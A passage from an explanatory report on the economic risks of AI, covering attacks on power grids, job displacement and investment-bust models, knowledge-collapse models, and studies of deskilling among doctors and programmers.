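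Defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, including companies that maintain widely used software, so that they could find flaws before attackers did and fix them. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 that nobody had planted.

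When Anthropic announced the Mythos Preview results, more than 99% of the flaws found were still unfixed. Software makers have to test each correction, since a hurried update can crash computers, as CrowdStrike's did, and some industrial equipment runs for decades and can't be updated without a shutdown. Attackers may therefore benefit first from a sudden advance in AI, and defenders may benefit more once they have caught up. In the worked example, attackers would shorten the 60-day interval between failures, while defenders would lengthen it and speed up software repairs. Better AI would do much less to shorten the wait for a replacement transformer.

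### Months without electricity

Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. Researchers commissioned by the island's government estimated that nearly 3,000 more people than usual died in the first five months. Many residents left for the mainland. But ships kept bringing food and fuel, and crews and equipment came from the rest of the United States.

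Published scenarios for a cyberattack usually include similar outside help. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge described a hypothetical attack that damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and cuts off power to 93 million people. Power returns to some areas within a day, while others wait for weeks. The attack would cost the US economy an estimated $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most severe version, which is about 1% to 6% of a year's output. This would be a severe loss for one region, but economies recover from much larger ones.

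Far worse predictions also circulate, including that a year without electricity could kill up to 90% of Americans. In a 2008 congressional hearing, a congressman cited that figure from a novel, and the chairman of a commission on electromagnetic attacks replied that it was in the correct range. He reasoned that the country could support perhaps 30 million people as a rural economy. This assumes that the whole grid stays down, that almost nobody improvises and that no other country helps. The figure is a worst-case guess, and nobody had modelled the repairs.

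The engineer David Denkenberger and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation he co-founded, have studied events that might stop electricity and industry almost everywhere, such as an extreme solar storm, nuclear explosions at high altitude or a very widespread cyberattack. Moersdorf, Denkenberger and colleagues estimated in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024) that such an event would cut yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat by 15–37% in the first year, while farmers still had stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticide, and by 35–48% once those ran out.

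Even with yields that low, there might be enough food. In 2013 Cassidy and colleagues estimated that people directly eat only about 55% of the calories in the world's crops, with most of the rest going to animals and fuel. If yields fell by 48%, the remaining 52% would be close to what people eat now, provided they ate the grain themselves. But yield measures output per hectare, and farmers without tractors might not be able to plant or harvest as many hectares. Without normal trucks or trains, people would also need another way to move the grain to cities. Denkenberger and colleagues have proposed substitutes, including vehicles that run on gas made from wood, ships refitted with sails, and a backup radio network to tell people what to do. Few of these exist at the necessary scale, and it is uncertain whether governments could organise them during a famine.

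The weakest assumption in the ALLFED scenario is that industry stops everywhere and for a long time. Hydroelectric plants produce about a seventh of the world's electricity, and many can start without a grid. If some of them survived, governments could direct their power to refineries, fertiliser plants and transformer factories first, and expand from there as the Spanish operators did from their islands. To stop industry everywhere, a cyberattack would also have to succeed against thousands of grids with different equipment. But unlike a solar storm, which ends within days, an attacker who still has access can strike again during the restart. Engineers would have to find and remove the intruder before they could trust the computers used for the repair.

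## Economic models of job displacement and an AI investment bust

AI could also start a slump by reducing spending while infrastructure, equipment and know-how are still intact. If AI succeeds quickly, employers may replace workers faster than those workers find other income, so spending may fall even though the economy can produce more than before. If it disappoints, companies may stop building data centres, share prices may drop, and shareholders may spend less.

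### How a productivity boom could cause a slump

Suppose a bank replaces its analysts with AI because AI is cheaper. The bank gains, but the analysts now spend less at other firms. If many employers do the same, sales fall short of what firms expected, and firms automate more to protect their profits. The analysts also struggle to repay mortgages based on a steady salary, so lenders take losses and lend less.

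Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, turns this story into a model and calls it a stress test, not a forecast. The labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers, changes over time by

−*D* − βπ + ρ.

Here *D* is the work that firms hand directly to AI, and π is the amount by which sales fall short of expectations. β measures how strongly firms respond to that shortfall by automating, and ρ is the new work that AI creates for people. Consumption then depends on the labour share *s* and output *Y*:

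*C* = [0.85*s* + 0.15(1 − *s*)]*Y*.

Chen assumes that workers spend 85% of their income and owners of capital only 15%. If the labour share falls from its starting value of 56% to 46%, consumption drops by seven percentage points of output. Chen acknowledges that studies put spending out of capital income at 30–40%. At 35%, consumption would drop by five points instead.

Who loses income also matters. The top fifth of American earners account for about 59% of consumer spending, and many of them have jobs that AI could do. If their incomes fell by 10% and they cut spending in proportion, total consumption would fall by about 6%.

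Workers' debts could make things worse. In Chen's example, a borrower whose income is 1.5 times the required loan payments has about a 2% chance of default in a year. A permanent 20% pay cut raises that to 18%, and a 30% cut raises it to 40%. Such defaults would threaten the whole financial system only if the losses lasted, hit many borrowers together and left them unable to renegotiate their loans. When car manufacturing declined in Detroit, local house prices collapsed, but this didn't by itself cause a national crisis.

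Chen ran the model with AI capability growing by 5%, 20% and 40% a year and no government response. At 5%, new work roughly offset automation. At 20%, consumption fell by 5–12% over ten years, and at 40% by 15–30%. The upper end is as bad as the average consumption disaster in the historical data described earlier. GDP could rise or fall, because automation cuts wages but also raises production. When Chen varied all the parameters together in 2,000 runs, the median run was benign, while about 14% produced a demand shortfall of more than 30%. That percentage depends on the parameter ranges Chen chose, so it isn't the probability of a crisis.

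Chen's main theoretical claim is that above some rate of AI progress, the spiral feeds itself until the labour share reaches zero. With the paper's own parameter values, the formula for that rate gives about 44% a year, and new tasks raise it slightly, so even the 40% scenario that Chen presents as explosive falls below it. The accompanying stability equation implies that a stronger response to weak sales makes the labour share more stable, the opposite of what Chen argues. The feedback also stops once firms learn to expect weak sales, because π compares sales with expectations.

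It is also unclear what "capability growing by 20%" means in practice. Chen cites METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI can complete. METR's January 2026 figures show that length doubling about every seven months since 2019, far faster than 40% a year. The model usefully explains how a spiral might work, but it gives no reliable figure for when one would start.

The wage data are at most weak evidence that AI has slowed wage growth. Across 22 groups of American occupations, wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in the groups more exposed to AI. More than half of that difference already existed in 2015–19, before ChatGPT, and the rest isn't statistically significant. Employment growth had no clear link to exposure.

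### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues), published by Anthropic through its Anthropic Institute in September 2026, presents a second model, which covers the American economy up to 2030. The model divides workers into two groups, and AI affects only the tasks of cognitive workers, who have management, professional, sales and office jobs and make up 62% of employment. Those displaced by AI look for work mainly in other occupations, which takes time because an accountant can't quickly become an electrician. Cognitive wages also adjust slowly, taking about a year to close half the gap to the level at which everyone would have work.

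| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use AI for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
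| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Without AI, unemployment would be 3.8% and the labour share 60%. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The extreme scenario would require AI's share of the economy's work to rise very quickly, from about 1.4% in mid-2026 (their estimate) to 30% by 2030.

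In that scenario, workers as a whole earn about as much as they would have without AI, because they receive a smaller share of a much larger economy. Cognitive workers' total pay is 31% lower, while other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. A transfer of about 9% of GDP would fully compensate cognitive workers and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off.

The model can't show whether Chen's spiral would happen, because it leaves out weak demand, business cycles and financial disruption. But combining its incomes with Chen's rule for consumption roughly indicates how total spending would change in the extreme scenario.

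| Consumption in 2030, compared with no AI | Owners spend 15% of capital income | Owners spend 35% |
|---|---|---|
| New capital is fairly easy to add (central case) | +8% | +17% |
| New capital is hard to add | −7% | +4% |

By this reasoning, consumption could fall, but only under the unfavourable assumptions that new equipment is scarce and its owners save nearly everything. Scarcity lets the owners charge more for the equipment, and wages fall.

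Consumption might rise and still not absorb all the extra output. In the model, output is 32% higher and consumption only 8% higher, and investors buy most of the extra output that consumers don't. This raises the capital stock to 56% above its usual path in less than four years, adding equipment worth about two years of GDP. If investors lost confidence partway through, the economy would face job displacement and an investment bust at the same time.

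### Adoption, new work and falling prices

New technologies have taken a long time to change the economy. *AI Paradox*, a Bank of Canada staff paper by Brault, Yang and Haghighi (2026), notes that electricity began to raise American manufacturing productivity only about 40 years after the first central power station opened. Computers took about a decade to show up in industry statistics. *AI Paradox* also cites research showing that the mix of American jobs was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release, although hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI had weakened.

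Slow adoption gives workers time to retrain and governments time to act. But AI is mostly software, which companies can distribute over the internet at almost no cost, so it may spread faster than electricity did. A recession could speed up adoption further. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that the United States has lost routine jobs mainly during downturns since the 1980s, which fits Chen's assumption that weak sales push firms to automate.

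New kinds of work could also employ the people AI displaces. Korinek and colleagues draw on estimates by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that new tasks in the United States roughly matched automated ones from 1947 to 1987 but replaced only about half of them from 1987 to 2017. In Chen's 20% scenario, tripling the rate at which new work appears makes the fall in the labour share much smaller. But unlike earlier machines, AI might learn the new tasks too, perhaps before people have finished training for them.

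Lower prices could protect living standards even if wages fell. If a household's monthly income drops from $6,000 to $5,400 while all prices drop by 10%, it can buy as much as before. But if it has a fixed mortgage payment of $2,000, the remaining $3,400 buys what about $3,780 used to buy, which is less than the $4,000 it previously had left after the mortgage. Falling prices therefore help people without debts more than the indebted professionals in Chen's model. Households also benefit less if companies keep the savings from AI as profit, or if AI does little to reduce the cost of housing and healthcare.

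### If AI investment disappoints

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, warned of the opposite shock, an AI investment bust, in its 2026 annual report. Fortune (2026) reports that the BIS compared the AI investment boom, worth about $1 trillion, to the canal and railway booms of the nineteenth century and the dot-com boom of the 1990s. Those earlier booms all began with a useful technology and ended in a fall in investment and a recession.

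In the BIS scenario, competing companies commit more money than their earnings can cover, and some borrow the rest. According to American Banker's *AI boom could cause the next economic crash, BIS warns*, the BIS's models suggest that this competition lowers the total return on the investment and could make it negative. Disappointing returns might lead lenders and shareholders to withdraw funding suddenly. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the boom relies increasingly on debt.

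Households would feel the bust through share prices. The BIS's *Progress and peril* notes that the value of shares relative to income has more than doubled since 2010 and has supported consumer spending. Economists at the European Central Bank think a severe fall is possible even without a speculative bubble, according to Wealth Professional's *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (2026).

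As a rough estimate, the $1 trillion spread over two years is about 1.6% of American GDP a year, so halving it would directly cut spending by about 0.8% of GDP. Domestic output would fall by less, because the United States imports many of the chips. If falling share prices also cost American households $10 trillion, and they spent three cents less for every dollar lost, consumption would fall by $300 billion, or about 1% of GDP. Together, these declines would make a recession likely, but not a depression unless banks and other lenders also got into financial trouble.

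Unofficial scenarios are similar. The Gulf Times opinion column *What if the AI boom goes into reverse* predicts that a 6% fall in investment, roughly 1% of GDP, would put the United States and Europe into recession. By Chen's figures, American consumption fell by only 0.3% in the dot-com recession of 2001, and output was nearly flat.

The bust and the displacement of workers could also happen together. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) warns that stronger competition might lead investors to lower their profit expectations, even if AI raises productivity. Cheap AI from many rival suppliers would hurt the companies that had borrowed to build it and give other employers even more reason to replace workers.

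### What would make the damage last

A government can usually fix a shortage of spending more easily than a shortage of transformers. It can lower interest rates, cut taxes or send people money so that idle equipment starts producing again. Even in Chen's worst case, where the labour share goes to zero, the machines still work and their owners receive all the income. A government could restore demand years later by taxing the owners and paying everyone else. Chen's spiral is therefore not a threshold of the kind described earlier, because it leaves productive capacity intact.

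The speed of government transfers matters, though. In Chen's 20% scenario, transfers worth 10% of output keep the labour share above 40% if they begin within six months. If they are worth only 3% and start after more than two years, the labour share falls by over 40%. Chen expects new transfer programmes to take one to three years. But in 2020 the American government began sending payments within weeks of the first lockdowns, and consumption recovered quickly after a 17% fall.

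Those payments were temporary, whereas displaced workers might need support every year. The IMF also warns that governments have already used up much of their room to borrow, and an investment bust would leave them with less by reducing tax revenue. If automation succeeded, there would be more to tax, since capital income in the extreme scenario is 81% higher than without AI. But governments would have to replace lost taxes on wages with taxes on profits, which companies can often move abroad.

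If the response failed, long unemployment could leave workers detached from the labour market, as it has after earlier recessions. Companies might also abandon useful projects. Railway lines kept carrying trains after their first owners went bankrupt, but AI chips become outdated within several years, so an unfinished data centre may lose much of its value before anyone restarts work. If the pattern Aikman and colleagues found holds, a recession as mild as the one in 2001 would do little lasting damage, but a very deep one could do more.

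Such a loss would still be only a delay, possibly a short one. A 10% loss that would otherwise take five years to make up would take about eight months at the extreme scenario's 15% growth. An economy could suffer serious scarring and still be richer than it would have been without AI. The exception is political breakdown, which could prevent a government from restoring demand at all.

### Dependence on AI after workers leave

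An economy loses less output from detached workers if AI can do their jobs. Korinek and colleagues tested this indirectly by changing how quickly cognitive wages adjust in the extreme scenario. Moving from fully flexible to very rigid wages raises unemployment from 3.1% to 15.2% and reduces GDP's gain over its path without AI from 36.6% to 29.2%. About one in eight workers loses a job, but output is only 5% lower than with flexible wages. If labour earned its usual 60% of income, losing that many workers would normally cut output by about 8%.

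When AI replaces workers, it reduces the damage from unemployment as long as it keeps working, but it also gives employers less reason to rehire them. If their skills fade and no one trains new workers, the economy becomes more dependent on AI.

The cost of that dependence could be large, because many tasks are hard to substitute for one another. A hospital can't make up for missing diagnoses by cleaning more rooms. With the degree of substitution that Korinek and colleagues assume, suppose AI does tasks that account for a fifth of spending. If AI fails and only a fraction *x* of that work still gets done, output as a share of its normal level is

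1/(0.8 + 0.2/*x*).

If people can do half of the work, output falls by 17%. If they can do only a quarter, it falls by 38%, far more than in the investment bust described above. The calculation assumes that nobody moves from other jobs to help, so it describes the first weeks better than the following years.

AI systems could stay in use after an investment bust. A bankrupt company's models would still exist as computer files, and another company could buy and run them, though perhaps at a higher price. A long failure of power, chips or trust in the systems would be more dangerous. Employers would then need to rehire people, and the speed of recovery would depend on how many could still do the work or teach it.

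## Models in which reliance on AI destroys shared knowledge

Two recent economic models describe how sensible everyday use of AI could leave fewer people able to do skilled work or teach it. In one, people study less because AI already gives them good advice, and shared knowledge goes out of date. In the other, firms automate the junior jobs in which people learn from experts. Both models are purely theoretical, and neither estimates how likely this loss is.

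### Learning as a by-product

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue that good decisions combine general knowledge with facts about one's own situation. For example, an investor needs to understand bonds and shares and to know how soon she will want the money.

People often acquire general knowledge and knowledge specific to their own problem through the same effort. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and learns something other engineers could use. If she posts the solution on a public forum, nearly all the benefit of the post goes to strangers, so that benefit hardly affects how much effort she puts in. General knowledge is therefore largely a by-product of people solving their own problems. When AI solves those problems for them, they lose their main reason to learn and produce less general knowledge as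 a result.

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of a person's errors. A judgement is adequate if its error is smaller than one unit. At precision *X*, the chance of that is

*G*(*X*) = 2Φ(√*X*) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if the person judges both the general question and her own situation adequately, so its chance of success is *G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*). Here *X* is the precision of general knowledge, which everyone shares, and *Y* is the precision of what she knows about her own case. Studying raises *Y*, and so does AI advice.

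The two chances multiply, so people gain more from studying their own case when general knowledge is good. They gain less when AI advice is good, because their judgement is already likely to be adequate and extra precision adds less to it.

### How quickly knowledge dates

General knowledge also has to keep up with a changing world, as new diseases appear and new financial products replace old ones. Its precision follows the rule

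*X*(*t* + 1) = 1/[*S* + 1/(*X*(*t*) + *L*)],

where *L* is the new general knowledge that people produce in a period and *S* is the rate at which knowledge dates. Suppose that *X* starts at 2, *S* is 0.25 and all learning stops. Then 1/*X* rises by 0.25 each period.

| Periods without learning | Precision of general knowledge | Chance of an adequate general judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 84% |
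| 2 | 1 | 68% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 52% |
| 14 | 0.25 | 38% |

Each halving takes twice as long as the one before, and *X* never reaches zero. The speed of the decline depends heavily on *S*, which must vary widely between subjects. Human anatomy hardly changes, while bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic within years. With *S* at 0.01, the first halving would take 50 periods instead of 2.

The model assumes that records never disappear and people can always read them, so old knowledge loses value only because the world changes. This is more optimistic than the Fogbank case, in which the staff had retired and the records were poor. The model is too pessimistic in another way, because it assumes the world eventually changes so much that everything people once knew becomes useless. Software manuals do go out of date, but arithmetic stays useful.

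### When falling knowledge becomes a trap

In the example above, people have to produce 2 units of new knowledge each period to keep *X* at 2. Keeping it at 1 takes a third of a unit, and keeping it at 0.5 takes about 0.07. A decline in *X* therefore tends to slow and stop, unless people cut their effort faster than the required amount falls.

How fast effort falls as its payoff falls depends on the cost of effort, which the model sets at *e*^α/α for an amount of effort *e*. The parameter α, which is above one, measures how steeply the cost curves upwards. The elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort falls when its payoff falls by 1%, is 1/(α − 1).

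Suppose *X* is already close to zero and then halves. The learning needed to maintain it falls to about a quarter of its previous level. The chance of an adequate general judgement, which determines the payoff to studying, falls to about 71% of its previous value. With an elasticity of 2, people still make half their earlier effort, which is more than enough for knowledge to grow again. With an elasticity of 5, they make only 18% of their earlier effort, which is too little, so knowledge keeps falling.

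The threshold is an elasticity of 4, or α − 1 equal to 1/4. If α − 1 is smaller than that, the state of zero general knowledge is locally stable, meaning that a community close to it drifts towards it. This condition does not depend on the AI's accuracy, so it can hold even for a community that has never used AI. Better AI raises the level below which knowledge declines to zero, and beyond a certain accuracy knowledge declines to zero from any starting point.

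The paper doesn't estimate any of these quantities, so the table below puts illustrative numbers into its equations. The table keeps *S* at 0.25 and assumes that people with neither AI nor study judge their own case adequately 68% of the time. It also assumes just enough learners for *X* to settle at 2 without AI.

| Chance of judging one's own case adequately with AI and no study | General knowledge in the long run, elasticity 1 | Chance that a decision succeeds, elasticity 1 | General knowledge in the long run, elasticity 5 |
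|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (no AI) | 2.0 | 61% | 2.0 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 64% | 0 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 66% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.8 | 61% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 42% | 0 |

With an elasticity of 1, moderately accurate AI improves decisions even though people know less, but very accurate AI worsens them because the loss of general knowledge outweighs the better advice. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, in which the best level of AI accuracy is less than perfect.

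With an elasticity of 5, general knowledge disappears once AI raises the chance in the first column from 68% to about 73%. That improvement seems too small to ruin a field. Reference books, professional advisers and search engines have also given people answers to their own problems, and shared knowledge survived. Either effort is less elastic than this in most fields, or the earlier aids also helped people pool what they knew, offsetting the damage. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), an appraisal of the model, similarly points to a long history of alarms about new technology and the mind.

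According to the same appraisal, nobody has measured the elasticity, although the main result depends on it. At an elasticity above 4, a 10% fall in the payoff would cut learning by more than a third. Most estimates of how working hours respond to pay are below 1. Learning could respond more strongly, since someone can drop a subject altogether, but 4 is still a high threshold.

Whether reliance on AI destroys shared knowledge probably varies between fields. Doctors have to complete years of training whether or not an AI could answer their questions. According to MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, AI erodes shared knowledge in such professions without eliminating it. Informal skills that people learn only when they need them lack the protection of required training.

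### Whether withdrawing the AI restores learning

If the elasticity is below 4, withdrawing the AI is enough for shared knowledge to recover, though the loss could last a long time. Even a community in the bottom row of the table would return to its old level of knowledge, because any amount above zero gives people enough reason to learn.

With an elasticity above 4, recovery depends on how far knowledge has fallen. Below a certain threshold, people learn too little to renew what they know, even without AI. In the example with an elasticity of 5, that threshold is about 0.03. If all learning stopped, *X* would take nearly 140 periods to fall that far, and by then people would make adequate general judgements only 13% of the time, so the community would have plenty of warning. With a little under half as many learners, however, *X* settles at 1 without AI, the threshold is about 0.17, and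 the community passes it after about 20 periods.

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. A regulator first suspends personalised AI advice, so that people have to study and general knowledge builds up again. Once enough knowledge has built up, the regulator allows AI back but permanently limits its accuracy, for example by adding random errors to its advice. They prove that no policy that eventually settles on a fixed limit does better. The best limit is below the accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable, and is about five-sixths of that accuracy when the elasticity is 5 and the pool of learners is very large.

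With this remedy, a community heading for collapse can still recover, but only if its knowledge starts above the threshold that applies without AI. Below that threshold, a regulator who can only weaken AI can do nothing more once AI is gone. In the proof, policies are also ranked by average welfare over an infinite future, so welfare lost during the moratorium has no weight, however long the moratorium lasts.

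*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls the remedy politically infeasible. A government would have to make a useful product worse and keep it that way, while people could presumably turn to better AI from abroad. The paper instead recommends stronger pooling of knowledge that people have checked, which also works in the original model. A larger pool raises general knowledge and lowers the threshold. In the example, a community stuck at *X* = 0.1 with the smaller pool would recover without AI if it could share knowledge with slightly more outsiders than it has members. But pooling offers limited protection against better AI, because once the pool is large, each doubling adds only a fixed amount to the AI accuracy the community can withstand.

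### AI and specialists as sources of general knowledge

The basic model assumes that only people learning for themselves produce general knowledge. That is already untrue in some fields. Computers have found new mathematical proofs and faster ways to multiply matrices, and they can check such results automatically. But where checking is slow or costly, training AI on its own output can make the AI worse.

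An extension of the model adds a fixed amount of knowledge from AI each period, whatever people do. General knowledge then never falls to zero, although better personal advice still reduces it. If people in the earlier example stop learning and AI supplies 5% of the learning that used to keep *X* at 2, *X* settles at about 0.58 and general judgements are adequate 56% of the time. If AI supplies only 1%, *X* settles at about 0.27 and general judgements are adequate 40% of the time. A small supply of knowledge from AI can therefore prevent complete collapse, but AI would have to replace most human learning to prevent a serious loss.

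In another extension, AI also helps by collecting and sharing what people discover, so the effective pool of learners grows exponentially with the AI's accuracy. General knowledge still vanishes eventually if the pool grows too slowly. To prevent this, the pool has to grow about twelvefold for each extra unit of precision if the elasticity is 5, but only by about 65% if it is 1. One extra unit is roughly the improvement that raises the chance of an adequate judgement from 68% to 84%.

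*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that learns from people's beliefs and then influences them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people learn. Systems that use local or specialised data do better, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, raises a different objection, that everyone in the model is alike, lives for one period and studies for private gain. Real communities include older specialists who maintain and pass on knowledge because they care about their dependants, apprentices or reputation. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whom some anthropologists credit with a large part in human evolution because they helped provide for their grandchildren. AI advice does not remove these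 specialists' reason to work, so they keep adding to general knowledge when others stop. Mathematically, their contribution has the same effect as the fixed supply from AI, and general knowledge can no longer settle at zero.

This objection greatly weakens the case for a permanent trap. In the example with an elasticity of 5 and the smaller pool, knowledge would recover after the AI was withdrawn if specialists supplied just 0.15% of normal learning, though recovery could be extremely slow at first. With the larger pool, far less would be enough. But the specialists would do little to prevent the loss of knowledge while everyone else kept using the AI.

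Specialists also die or retire, so if young people stop learning a subject, a generation of committed experts only delays its decline. Financial incentives may add to the decline. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, argues that markets reward private predictions much more than the checking and sharing of knowledge, an imbalance the model leaves out.

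Perhaps the model's strongest assumption is that good personal advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge. A patient can benefit from the right prescription without understanding the disease, and an AI agent that carries out a task itself may need even less from its user. In such cases, ignorance would do little harm while the AI worked. But the model also assumes that the AI's advice stays just as accurate when human knowledge disappears, although AI gets much of its information from people. If the advice got worse too, users who had stopped learning might not be able to tell.

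### Fewer places beside the best experts

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide 2026, first released in 2025) models how one generation of experts succeeds another. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Novices do routine work for an expert, pick up that expert's tacit knowledge, and later become equally skilled. The Nazi dismissals provide some evidence that the quality of mentors matters, since German departments suffered most when they lost their leading scientists.

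The economy grows because the best experts each train more than one novice, while the least skilled experts find no profitable work and train nobody. If each working expert employs *n* novices, output grows in the long run by a factor of

*n*^θ

per generation. The parameter θ lies between zero and one and is higher when exceptional experts are more common.

If AI takes over some routine work, so that each expert needs Δ fewer novices, the best experts train fewer successors and the displaced novices go to less skilled experts. Those novices learn less and later become worse teachers, so growth can slow even if every novice still has a job.

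After *t* generations, output compared with what it would have been without the new automation is

(*m*/*h*)^Δ × (1 − Δ/*n*)^(−(1 − θ)) × (1 − Δ/*n*)^(θ*t*),

where *m* is the productivity of machines and *h* that of novices. The first term is the gain from using machines that do the work better. The second is the gain from less skilled experts, who can now hire novices and start producing. Both are immediate and permanent. The third is the loss from slower learning, which starts at nothing and compounds with each generation.

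Ide illustrates this with an example in which machines are twice as productive as novices, θ is 0.5, and automation reduces *n* from 1.7 to 1.2. If each period lasts ten years, as the example's discount rate suggests, annual growth falls from about 2.7% to 0.9%.

| Years after automation | Output compared with no new automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | +68% |
| 10 | +41% |
| 20 | +19% |
| 30 | about equal |
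| 50 | −30% |
| 100 | about −70% |

For a generation, the economy would appear to do very well. Even after a century, output would be about four times its level just before automation, but without automation it would have been about fourteen times that level. This is a growth loss as defined at the start, and it becomes very large even though output never falls. Growth stops completely only if each expert needs no more than one novice, because the best skills then no longer spread to more people. If experts need fewer than one novice each, some novices have nobody to learn from.

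In this example, the losses from automation outweigh the gains if people discount the future by less than about 4.6% a year, ignoring the cost of the machines. Markets don't prevent automation that does more harm than good, because novices can't pay for the training it removes. Most have no savings, and banks can't repossess knowledge if a borrower defaults. Novices can at most offer to work for nothing, which is worth less when a machine does the work better. A leading expert therefore automates the job without taking account of what the novice would have learned.

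The damage would be only partly reversible. If the economy in the example gave up the automation after 50 years, growth would return to its old rate, but experts would by then be less skilled than they would otherwise have been. Output would stay about 33 years behind its old path.

The result also depends on how experts use the time AI saves them. If a lawyer needs half as many juniors per case but takes on three times as many cases, she trains more people, and growth speeds up. New kinds of work that need juniors would have a similar effect. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the displacement of juniors better, citing a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted generative AI reduced junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment did not change. But nobody has systematically tracked where the displaced juniors went, so there is no direct evidence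 that they ended up with worse mentors.

Ide's basic model also assumes that novices can learn only by working beside an expert. Some evidence supports the value of such contact. At one large American company, younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Losing a place beside a leading expert would matter less if AI could teach some of the expert's tacit knowledge, or if novices could learn more by experimenting.

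However, the model rules out the worst kind of loss, in which the best techniques disappear. It assumes an unlimited range of skill, with a few experts always far better than the rest, and it assumes those experts always find novices to train. The best techniques may therefore spread slowly, but they are never lost. In a real field with only a few dozen practitioners, automation could leave the last of them without a successor.

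## Measured effects of AI use on skills and shared knowledge

The models above assume that people learn less when AI does their work for them. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, researchers have tested parts of this assumption on doctors, programmers and students. Accounts of the results often conflate three claims: that people perform worse without a tool they are used to, that learners who rely on it never acquire the skill, and that society can no longer regain the skill.

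There is some disputed evidence that people perform worse without AI after using it, and better evidence that they can fail to learn skills while using it. A doctor who has become less attentive may only need practice, but a trainee who never learned the skill needs a teacher. A society loses a skill permanently only if no teachers remain and nobody can work it out again. None of the studies below tests whether a society could regain a lost skill.

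### Doctors working without their usual AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on certain days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

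However, lost skill doesn't easily explain the whole pattern. When doctors used AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% the same clinics had achieved before they had any AI. Earlier trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points, so if the doctors had only become dependent on it, switching it on should have restored the old rate. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the clinics used the spare capacity for people on waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. But the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could be due to chance, so this objection isn't decisive either.

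Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. That would be a lapse of attention, which is easier to reverse than a loss of ability. Detection of advanced adenomas and cancers did not fall.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only this one study. A longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed doctors at a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023. It found no decline in unaided detection across more than 4,700 matched examinations, according to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better, and weaker ones stayed about the same. The Japanese team included developers of the AI system, which is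 a reason for some caution, but the study's three-year span makes it a much better test of lasting damage than a three-month study.

### Learning with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two exercises and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. All participants then took a quiz without AI.

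The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). Shen and Tamkin also report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Because the groups were small, the data are consistent with a gap anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points. AI users finished slightly sooner on average, though that could be chance. All of them completed both exercises, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second.

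The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the exercises and probably learned from fixing them, while the typical AI user ran into one. How much people learned also varied greatly with how they used the assistant.

| How participants used the AI | Number | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
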